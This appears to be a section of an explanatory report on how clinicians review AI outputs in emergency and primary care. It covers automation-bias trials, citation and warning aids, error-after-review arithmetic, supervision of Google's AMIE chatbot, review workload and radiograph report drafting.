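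Reading drafts takes time too. In another health system that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply and wrote longer replies. The research team described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) plans to measure how long doctors spend editing drafts. An emergency department has less time to spare than a clinic answering messages, so it would want that measurement before adopting AI-drafted discharge instructions.

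### Explanations and citations

An obvious way to help clinicians catch a model's errors is to show them why it gave its answer. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of this, which predates the current language models. They gave hospital clinicians nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The participants included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

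Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Predictions from systematically biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse this drop.

These visual explanations highlight where a model found its evidence, but a model can focus on the right area and still draw the wrong conclusion. The same system also produces both the answer and the explanation, so a wrong answer may come with reasons that fit it. Explanations seem to add little even to good predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent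 when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 percent when they also saw its explanation, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said there was still a lot to do to develop better explanation tools.

Language models can provide citations, which a reader should be able to check more easily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. They built CORA, which searches guidelines, a textbook and case reports before it answers a question about skin disease, and shows the passages it relied on. In the part of the study with doctors, an open model, Llama-4 Scout, wrote the answers.

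Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

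The citations helped when CORA was right. Among physicians who had started with a wrong answer, 76.9 percent switched to CORA's correct one if they judged that a passage supported it, compared with 34.0 percent if they found no support. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, support had the opposite effect:

| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | Share |
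|---|---|---|
| No passage seemed to support CORA | 23 of 25 | 92.0% |
| At least one passage seemed to support CORA | 8 of 23 | 34.8% |

Chanda and colleagues describe the typical misleading citation as a source that covers the right disease or drug but lacks the evidence needed for the answer. A hurried doctor may check only that the source is on the right subject and believe that they have verified the answer, which can make such a citation worse than none.

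The size of this effect is uncertain because it rests on 48 decisions and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Misleading passages may have turned up more often on harder questions, where physicians were less sure of their first answer. The task was also unlike urgent care, since physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease with no patients and no time pressure.

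But the citations did help indicate whether an answer was right. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them found support for its answer in the citations, and 65.8 percent when they did not. A doctor who finds no support in the cited source therefore has good reason to doubt the answer, though finding support is a weaker reason to believe it. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that warn doctors when the search found little, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that is only on the same subject, and require an explicit check before doctors change an answer.

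### A warning from three other models

The Lahore group tested a different remedy, a warning aid, in its next trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) posted the results in June as a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six vignettes with or without the aid. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

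The aid had two parts. One was a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, meant to stop physicians from expecting too much or too little of it. The other was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in each case. Three language models from different families each rated the recommendation, and the physician saw the average as a number and a traffic-light colour. A low rating was a signal to check that recommendation more carefully.

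Physicians with the aid scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. The 95 percent interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or large. Because the comparison covered all six vignettes, it also included any harm the aid did by casting doubt on the three sound recommendations. The trial can't show which part of the aid helped, since physicians received both parts or neither. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a requirement of at least 10 hours of training, while the first trial required 20. The model had also changed, so the results don't show that the aid recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

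Independent ratings would help a hurried doctor see which recommendations to examine most closely, but the three models behind the traffic light may not be independent. Suppose each overlooks one wrong recommendation in ten. All three would overlook the same one once in a thousand wrong recommendations (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their mistakes were unrelated, and once in ten if they always made the same mistakes. The true figure probably lies between the two, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. For example, if a triage note describes the pain of a torn aorta as indigestion and misleads ChatGPT, it may well mislead the other three models, and the physician would then see a wrong diagnosis with a green light beside it. Chanda and colleagues' findings on citations suggest that the physician might be more likely to accept the error than if there had been no light.

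Averaging can also hide an important disagreement. If two models give ratings of 90 and 85, and a third detects a serious problem and gives a 20, the average is 65, which looks like mild uncertainty across all three. A physician would want to know what the problem was.

The gain of 7.6 points may be larger than a department would see in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. The cases were not necessarily difficult for language models, so another model could have solved them correctly and noticed that its answer didn't match the recommendation. ChatGPT's own errors are more likely to occur in cases that are hard for all the models. A fairer test would use recommendations that ChatGPT got wrong by itself.

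### Forming a view first

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer has something to compare that answer with. Sterz and colleagues, citing earlier research, reported that doing this reduces anchoring somewhat but that people dislike it. There is little evidence that it helps with language models.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared two ways for clinicians to work with AI. Either the AI gave a first opinion and the clinician responded to it, or the clinician went first and the AI gave a second opinion. Both improved diagnostic performance over conventional resources, but clinicians and AI working together were not automatically better than the AI alone. The result does not strongly support requiring clinicians to go first.

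*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the work to the other. This appears to be evidence against having clinicians commit to an answer before comparing it with the AI's, but it is only indirect, because a hand-off isn't quite the same as that practice.

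Every physician in the dermatology study committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, so the study can't show what difference that order made. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65 percent). When they were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to switch in 61 of 171 (36 percent). Writing an answer down may strengthen a doctor's attachment to it, whether or not it is correct. If so, whether going first makes patients safer would depend on how often the doctor's first answer is right, and a junior doctor's first answer about an unfamiliar illness is often wrong.

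Recording a clinician's first answer also lets a department see what the model changed. Without the physicians' unaided answers, Chanda and colleagues would have known that 82.6 percent of final answers were correct, but not that the model's output had led doctors to abandon correct answers.

Doctors also need to find out afterwards whether they or the model was right. An earlier analysis of 74 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and other fields, found that people and AI together did no better on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines these experiments and argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants after each case whether they had been right. The physicians in the dermatology study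 received no such feedback either. With it, they might have learned when to distrust CORA. Emergency physicians often never hear what happened to a patient, so they would have a harder time learning when to distrust their own tools unless someone tells them the outcomes.

### Better than the doctor, worse than the model

These experiments are all small, so pooled results are useful. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta, describes an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

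Doctors do better on average with a tool than without it, which is the comparison that matters to a hospital deciding whether to give them one. The claim that a tool is safe because a doctor checks it depends on a different comparison, between the tool with a doctor and the tool alone. In that comparison, adding the doctor often makes no difference or makes the results worse.

*AI Consilium* reports that reviews published in 2026 also found that doctors assisted by language models did better on several measures of diagnosis, though the effect varied between models, study designs and types of case. It adds that publication bias was substantial, meaning that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published, so the true average benefit may be smaller. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a survey of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than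 patient outcomes.

### When review lowers the number of errors

A short formula shows how a competent reviewer can leave more errors than the model made. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the catch rate, and *f* the false-override rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the wrong outputs, which leaves *e*(1 − *d*) errors. The correct outputs make up a share 1 − *e* of the total, and the reviewer spoils *f* of these, which adds (1 − *e*)*f*. Altogether:

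errors after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the share of errors would simply be *e*. Review lowers it only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, or in words, if the reviewer corrects more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. Here are four illustrative cases, none of them taken from a study:

| Model's error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*d*) | False-override rate (*f*) | Errors after review |
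|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 2% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The same reviewer reduces the errors of a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time but more than doubles those of a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time. This is because the better model leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that the reviewer might wrongly override. With a catch rate (*d*) of 60 percent and a false-override rate (*f*) of 2 percent, review breaks even at a model error rate of *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 3.2 percent. In the third row, the catch rate is one third, as in the study of drafted messages, and review slightly increases errors even when the model is wrong 5 percent of the time. For review to help with the better model at a 60 percent catch rate, the reviewer would have to wrongly override no more than about 6 in every 1,000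 correct outputs.

The dermatology study reports enough counts to apply the formula to real decisions. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5 percent. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34 percent. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67, a false-override rate of 10.4 percent. The physicians using CORA therefore made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 for CORA alone and 215 for the physicians alone.

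In nearly all of those 67 decisions, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not accept CORA's correct one. That differs from crossing out a correct line in a draft. Doctors reject good advice more often when asked to solve a case than when asked to check a text, so the false-override rate is probably lower for drafted notes. Reviewers of drafts may also catch fewer errors, since they have no answer of their own to compare with the draft.

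Reviewers who become more suspicious of a model tend to catch more of its errors but also wrongly override more of its correct outputs. Any aid that makes doctors doubt the model can have both effects, so training that only warns them about AI errors could increase the total number of errors. Reviewers may also become less vigilant as a model improves, which would lower the catch rate. If the catch rate fell from 60 to 30 percent and the false-override rate stayed the same, the break-even error rate would rise from 3.2 to about 6.3 percent.

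The formula counts errors but ignores how much harm each one does. With the 1 percent model, a reviewer of 10,000 outputs would correct 60 of its 100 errors and spoil 198 correct outputs. This increases total harm if all errors are equally serious, but reduces it if the average error caught would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as the average error introduced (198 divided by 60), which is quite possible in triage. Suppose the model's errors are all missed emergencies, each as harmful as 20 over-triages, and the reviewer's mistakes are all over-triages. Review would then cut total harm by half while more than doubling the number of errors. But reviewers can also miss emergencies. A nurse who overrules a correct rating and sends a patient with a heart attack back to the waiting room does the same harm as a model that missed it.

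## Where in the workflow should the clinician's check sit?

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on when the output reaches them and what they can still do about it. A nurse who spots a wrong triage level while the patient is at the desk can change it in seconds, but an hour later has to find the patient in the waiting room first. A hospital has four main options for where to put the check.

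| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and the clinician signs | A finished note, report or reply, and the record behind it | Before the draft takes effect | Sign, edit or discard it |
| The clinician decides first and the AI checks | An alert or second opinion on their own decision | Just after deciding | Keep the decision or change it |
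| Live supervision | The AI's conversation with the patient | As it happens | Interrupt, correct or take over |
| Asynchronous supervision | A transcript, a summary and proposed advice | Minutes to days later, before the advice goes out | Approve, edit or contact the patient |

### The AI drafts and the clinician signs

A doctor can check an AI's draft most easily after examining the patient, because by then they know what it should contain. If they read the draft before the examination, it may influence what they look for.

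Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, tested this kind of early draft. Emergency physicians open their notes with a sentence that sums up the patient's history and complaint. GPT-4o wrote that sentence from earlier hospital records, and 21 emergency physicians compared it with the treating doctor's version without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the doctor's in 38. They also rated GPT-4o's sentences more accurate, at 4.18 out of 5 compared with 3.40 for the doctors'.

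The researchers dropped 12 of the 111 completed comparisons because the complaint they gave the model, taken from the triage nurse's entry, didn't match the complaint in the doctor's sentence. This was reasonable in a test of writing quality, but in a working department those 12 drafts would need the most correction, since the model may have summarised the patient's history around the wrong problem. A doctor who read the summary first might not ask what else had brought the patient in.

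Signing is also less work than editing. In the study of drafted portal messages, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, even though they had no other tasks at the time. A department can reduce the risk of missing errors by showing the source of each statement beside the draft and by withholding the draft until the doctor has seen the patient, but neither measure helps if the doctor signs without reading.

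### The clinician decides first and the AI checks

In one workflow, the clinician examines the patient and enters a diagnosis, an order or a discharge decision. The software then compares the entry with the record and raises an alert if something looks wrong. The clinician keeps or changes the entry. AI Consult, a tool for primary care clinics, works this way.

If the software fails, the patient gets the care they would have had without it, and the clinician has to read only the alerts. The main danger is that clinicians come to treat the absence of an alert as approval. A doctor who double-checked every child's dose before the software arrived may stop doing so, leaving nobody to catch an error the software misses. A wrong alert can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct decision.

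Evidence on the timing of alerts comes mostly from older software. In *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, Born, Schwarz and colleagues reviewed 83 emergency department studies found in a 2023 search. Only 6 of the 18 systems that sent alerts before the physician had reached a diagnosis showed a benefit, compared with 8 of 9 reference tools that physicians could choose to consult at the same stage. Alerts worked well after the diagnosis. Sixteen of 17 systems that questioned an order for a scan improved at least one outcome, as did all 11 that suggested a different drug or dose.

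Born and colleagues suggest that physicians ignore early alerts because they are already taking in too much information, and become more receptive once they have a working diagnosis. That is plausible, but the early and late alerts also had different purposes. Many early systems were designed to detect a disease such as sepsis and recommended several actions at once, whereas a late alert typically flagged a possible problem with one order. The three early systems that improved adherence to guidelines each recommended a single action, such as one blood test. So keeping an alert short and specific may matter as much as showing it late. Many of the benefits were changes in what doctors ordered, which don't always make patients healthier.

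### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chat system that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with real patients from April to November 2025. The study took place at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital where o1 was compared with two physicians, and was funded by Google's parent company. In October, Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* that *The Lancet* had published the study.

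The patients had booked urgent care appointments for a single complaint, and the clinic's triage staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. All the patients were adults who were known to the practice and spoke English as their primary language. The researchers excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Of the 114 patients who began a session with AMIE, 100 completed it.

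Each patient typed to AMIE from home, up to five days before the appointment, while sharing their screen on a video call. One of seven internal medicine physicians watched the whole conversation with their own camera and microphone off. The supervisor had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- significant emotional distress related to the AI;
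- a potential for clinical harm that the supervisor recognised in the conversation;
- a request from the patient to stop.

At the end of the chat, AMIE gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The supervisor then spoke to the patient on the same call, addressing any concerns and correcting any errors. This debrief mattered because no clinician had approved the list before the patient read it.

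No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions a supervisor made a remark to the patient during or after the conversation. One asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained which changes should send the patient to emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, citing the *Lancet* version, reports one hallucination (a made-up fact) and clinical clarifications in five cases. These counts may differ because the journal version classes more of the supervisors' comments as clarifications.

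In these cases, the supervisors' freedom to speak to the patient was more useful than their power to end the chat. A patient who doesn't know which symptoms require hospital care is at some risk over the next five days, but that risk doesn't justify ending the chat. A supervisor who could only end it would have had to either stop a mostly sound chat or leave the patient without that information.

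The study also had a second check, which worked less well. The clinician who saw the patient at the appointment was never the supervisor, and was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments that took place, and in 16 of those they reported having had no chance to review either document. They had evidently read the material for the other 44, and it is unknown whether they did for the 38 appointments without surveys. AMIE had no connection to the clinic's records, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the senior doctor overseeing them.

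Clinicians who had read the material found it helpful in 33 of the 44 cases. One rated it somewhat harmful because they feared that the mention of lymphoma among the possible diagnoses had made the patient anxious, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 90 percent of patients but came first for only 56 percent, so many patients read a list that began with a condition they did not have. A supervisor watching for immediate danger would have had little reason to interrupt when this happened.

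Live supervision also excluded people who only had a phone, because the screen-sharing call needed a laptop or desktop computer. About 7 percent of enrolled patients dropped out because of problems with their devices, and several supervisors spent the start of the session helping patients with passwords and microphone settings. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have behaved differently because they knew a doctor was watching.

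The supervisors may also have been unusually alert. The seven physicians shared 100 chats, about 14 each, so they had little time to become less vigilant, and they knew that safety was the study's main question.

### What no stops in 100 chats can establish

A run of 100 chats without a stop is evidence against common dangers, but only weak evidence against rare ones. Let *p* be the chance that any one chat needs stopping. If the chats are independent, the chance that none of the 100 needs stopping is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

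| True rate of chats that need stopping | Chance of no stops in 100 chats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 2 in 100 | 13% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |

Even if one chat in a hundred needed stopping, more than a third of studies of 100 chats would record no stops. The usual upper 95 percent bound is the rate at which a study would have only a 5 percent chance of recording none. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 percent. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so at that rate about 43 chats would have needed stopping.

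Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 consecutive chats with no stop, which would take 20 years at this study's pace.

The 3 percent figure is also too low, for two reasons. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. For either model alone, the bound is nearly 6 percent. The calculation also counts only the chats that supervisors stopped, so it misses any danger they didn't recognise. If they recognised 60 percent of dangerous chats, the bound on the share of dangerous chats would be about 5 percent (3 divided by 0.6).

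The result applies only to patients like those in the study. None of them went on to emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would send a real patient there in time. Screening also let two people reach the chat with a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that should have excluded them, because their records listed a different complaint from the one they wanted to discuss. A patient who books an appointment for heartburn and then describes symptoms of a heart attack would get through in the same way.

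The 100 chats also can't be used to estimate how often live supervisors catch serious errors, because no serious errors were recorded. Placing a simulated patient with hidden danger signs among the real ones, without the supervisor's knowledge, would have tested this directly.

### Asynchronous supervision with a guardrail

A version of AMIE called guardrailed AMIE withholds advice until a doctor approves it, so a physician doesn't have to watch every chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, which Google researchers published in July 2025, tested this version in simulated consultations.

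Guardrailed AMIE first interviews the patient about their symptoms and history, then asks questions to distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. It ends by summarising the patient's answers and asking them to correct any mistakes. Throughout, it must not give individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A second AI component, the guardrail agent, checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, making up to three attempts.

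Another component then writes a note in a format that doctors already use, covering what the patient reported, any measurements or findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing doctor reads the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on one screen. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either signs off on the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

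The researchers chose 60 medical conditions, and a laboratory that specialises in practical exams for clinicians wrote a scenario for actors about each one. Each actor performed the same scenario three times: once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced primary care doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing which of the three had done the interview, and a separate panel of doctors judged the results.

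| | Guardrailed AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the interview | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Right diagnosis named first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Panel rated the reviewed case favourably overall | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The comparison with doctors is weak evidence about the doctors' ability. Doctors learn to form a diagnosis and share it as they talk, but these doctors had to suppress that habit while typing, and they weren't trained for the task. A language model also scored the diagnoses in the third row. The researchers caution against applying the differences to real practice.

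The panel judged the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of the AMIE cases, though the shares for the two human groups were lower still, at 40.0 and 28.3 percent. In 43.3 percent of the AMIE cases, the panel found that the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7 percent it thought there was too little information to send any message. The advantage of the AMIE cases therefore seems to come mostly from better material reaching the overseer, and much less from the overseer's work on it.

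The overseers' edits made AMIE's list of diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios and better in only 4. By the formula for errors after review, they introduced more diagnostic errors than they corrected. But their edits improved AMIE's recommendations for follow-up and consistently removed facts that AMIE had made up. Some edits may also have seemed harmful because the overseers and the panel grading them disagreed about what a note is for. An overseer who shortens a note for a busy colleague can lose marks from a panel that values completeness.

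The study did not directly measure over-reliance. The overseers approved 56 of the 60 AMIE messages, yet the panel faulted the editing of 26, which could mean that the overseers accepted too much. But they weren't signing passively, since they saw a clinically significant reason to edit the message in 45 percent of AMIE cases. They approved messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants just as often. Because they did not know which cases came from AMIE, the study couldn't show whether doctors defer more to a machine than to a colleague. Measuring that would require planting errors, as in the Lahore trial, and telling only some overseers the source.

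An overseer also can't check information that was never collected from the patient. Each scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms, and AMIE covered 64.2 percent of them on average, compared with 40.0 and 51.7 percent for the human groups. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten in every case. But when an important question is missed, the overseer can only fix this by contacting the patient, and the overseers chose a follow-up consultation in just 4 AMIE cases. Several told the researchers afterwards that the two options were too rigid. They wanted to ask the patient something directly, or to escalate a case without booking another consultation.

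If a guardrail enforced the rule against advice literally, it could stop the chatbot from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, because that is a recommendation tailored to the patient. Any real service would need to exempt emergency instructions and test the exemption as thoroughly as the rule.

Some services fall between live and asynchronous supervision. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. A check within 15 minutes is soon enough for a question about a rash, but it may be too late if the patient has already read a reassuring reply about chest pain.

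### The time that review takes

Suppose a department's AI tools produce 40 outputs an hour and each takes two minutes to review properly. That is 80 minutes of work every hour, more than a single reviewer can do even with no patients of their own. The reviewer has to skim, let a queue build up or skip some outputs.

If 40 outputs arrive each hour, a reviewer can keep up only by skimming, spending 90 seconds on each output instead of two minutes, without a pause all shift. A reviewer who takes two minutes finishes 30 an hour and leaves 10. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 80 outputs are waiting, and the last will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the reviewer skips the extra 10 each hour instead, a quarter of all outputs go out unread. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors in the outputs they read then catches 45 percent overall.

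Interruptions make this worse. Golchini and colleagues report that emergency physicians are interrupted 12 to 13 times an hour. If each interruption takes a minute from review, the reviewer has about 48 minutes left and can finish 24 outputs, so the queue grows by 16 an hour.

The four arrangements need very different amounts of this time. The following figures are illustrative and assume 40 patients an hour and 20 minutes per typed consultation. For asynchronous supervision, they use the guardrailed AMIE study's finding that reviewing a case took about 60 percent of the time doctors had needed for a full typed consultation in an earlier study.

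| Arrangement | Review time | Minutes of review per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and the clinician signs | 2 minutes per draft | 80 | 1.3 |
| The clinician decides first and the AI checks | 2 minutes per alert, on 1 decision in 10 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Live supervision | 20 minutes per chat | 800 | 13.3 |
| Asynchronous supervision | 12 minutes per case | 480 | 8 |

Asynchronous supervision saves 40 percent of the doctor's time in this comparison, but it still takes far longer than two minutes. The overseers found the work demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. A hospital that allows only two minutes for such a case should expect its doctors to skim the notes.

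Having the AI check second adds little work if it raises few false alarms, because the clinician was going to make the decision anyway. The work rises quickly as false alarms increase. If the software flagged half of all decisions, the alerts would take up 40 minutes of every hour, and doctors would soon dismiss them unread. Selective review is another way to reduce the workload.

A drafting tool is worth having only if its drafts save clinicians more time in writing than they take to check. If each draft takes two minutes to check but saves only one minute of writing, 40 drafts an hour add 40 minutes of work to the department every hour, and clinicians will be under strong pressure to stop reading them.

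### Three settings

The leader of a resuscitation team has no time to read a list of diagnoses, because the patient may die within minutes. The leader should decide first, and the AI should give an alert only for a specific, checkable danger, such as a drug dose ten times too high for the patient's weight. The late alerts on drugs and doses that Born and colleagues reviewed come closest to this, although probably few of the doctors who received them were working this fast. It would make sense for another team member to receive the alert and judge whether to interrupt the leader. The AI can draft the record of the resuscitation for the leader to check once the patient is stable.

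A triage nurse already has to assess the patient and choose an urgency level, so recording the nurse's rating before showing the software's takes almost no extra time. One possible rule is to give the patient the more urgent of the two ratings until someone reviews the case. Suppose that, out of 1,000 arrivals, the nurse misses 10 of 100 emergencies and over-triages 90 of the other 900 patients, while the software misses 5 and over-triages 45. Under this rule, an emergency is missed only if both miss it. That would happen in about 0.5 of the 100 emergencies if their errors were unrelated, and in 5 if the nurse also missed every case the software missed. With unrelated errors, the number of over-triaged patients would rise from 90 to about 130.

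Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how crowded the department is. The rule also protects patients from the most dangerous kind of deference, where a nurse lowers a correct rating because the AI gave a lower one. But the rule is a proposal based on arithmetic. Born and colleagues excluded systems that act before a physician assesses the patient, so their findings on timing don't cover the triage desk.

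Asynchronous supervision fits well in a same-day clinic, where there is more time and the clinician's visit with the patient provides a second check. The AI can take the history beforehand and withhold its diagnoses, and the clinician can read the summary, examine the patient and ask any questions the AI missed. This works only if the clinic sets aside time for reading. Some clinicians in the Boston study found it inefficient to receive the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they had to review the same patient twice.

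Live supervision is too expensive for a clinic to use permanently, but it makes sense for the first patients. The Boston researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to read every transcript and check that the supervision was working. A clinic could do the same when it introduces its own system and again whenever it changes the model.

### Escalation and absent reviewers

Every arrangement needs a faster route for emergencies than its ordinary review. If a patient tells a chatbot at 9 p.m. that their worst-ever headache began suddenly an hour ago, the chatbot should immediately tell them to seek emergency care, in wording that clinicians have approved in advance, rather than hold its answer for review in the morning. At the same time, the system should call a named person on duty through a channel they don't use for routine drafts. If that person doesn't acknowledge the call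 within a few minutes, the system should call someone else.

The clinic must also decide in advance what happens when the reviewer is busy, ill or offline. An unsigned draft should stay unsent, and the clinician should write the text themselves if the patient can't wait. If nobody reads an AI alert, the clinician's own decision stands. A live chat should not begin without a supervisor, and if the supervisor's connection drops, the chat should pause and show the patient a number to call. When supervision is asynchronous, the clinic should tell the patient when to expect an answer and what to do if they get worse before then. If the deadline passes without an answer, another clinician should take the case or phone the patient.

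The last case is the easiest to overlook, because the clinic can't see a patient who is waiting at home. Two of the 100 patients who completed a chat in Boston never had the appointment at which a clinician was to discuss it with them. The clinic cancelled one patient's telehealth visit because the law required her to be in Massachusetts and she was elsewhere. The other patient's symptoms had gone by the time of the appointment. Both later saw their own doctors and came to no harm, but for a time each had a list of possible diagnoses from an AI and no appointment to discuss it.

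## What changes when the model reads images?

To check a drafted radiograph report, a doctor has to look at the radiograph itself, because a wrong report can read just as well as a right one.

### From image to draft

A model that drafts image reports combines an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, with a language model, which turns those numbers into text. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe a common design in which the encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes how they relate. Another component converts the result into the numerical form that the language model uses for words. The language model can then use the image and the patient's written history together to write the report.

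*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes software that drafts radiograph reports at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. The software places the new radiograph on the right half of a square and an earlier one on the left, and the encoder cuts the square into 4,096 patches. The language model also receives the reason for the examination, the time since the earlier radiograph, and the name of the radiologist who will read the new one. The software produces a draft in about three seconds.

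A photograph of a rash or a picture of a heart tracing can go through the same steps. CT and MRI scans consist of many slices, so they need an encoder that handles the whole stack.

Older detectors do much less than models that draft reports. The company Harrison.ai explains in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) that its current products look for a predefined set of findings, which is only one part of a radiologist's work. A detector for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space around it) gives the doctor one specific claim to check, while a drafted report may contain a dozen, many of them that something is normal. But a draft can also state how large the pneumothorax is and whether the patient already has a chest drain. Huang and colleagues point out that detectors ignore this context and may alert the team to collapsed lungs it already knows about.

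### Emergency doctors often act first

In an emergency department, the first person to interpret a radiograph is often a resident doctor or nurse practitioner with no specialist training in imaging. The trial protocol *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* cites estimates that staff miss a fracture on 3.7 to 8.7 percent of the 2.1 million radiographs that emergency departments in England order each year. That would be 78,000 to 183,000 missed fractures a year.

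If a department gives these staff AI drafts, the person checking a draft may have wanted help because they were unsure of the image. A radiologist may find a mistake only after the patient has left. Huang and colleagues describe an emergency department that sent a patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist had looked at the radiograph.

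Even radiologists may look less carefully when the software finds no abnormality. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest radiographs in which AI shortened the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds for radiographs it rated as normal, but hardly changed it for the others. Saving time on normal images is sensible, but the radiographs rated as normal will include any whose only abnormality the software missed.

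### Invented, missed and misplaced findings

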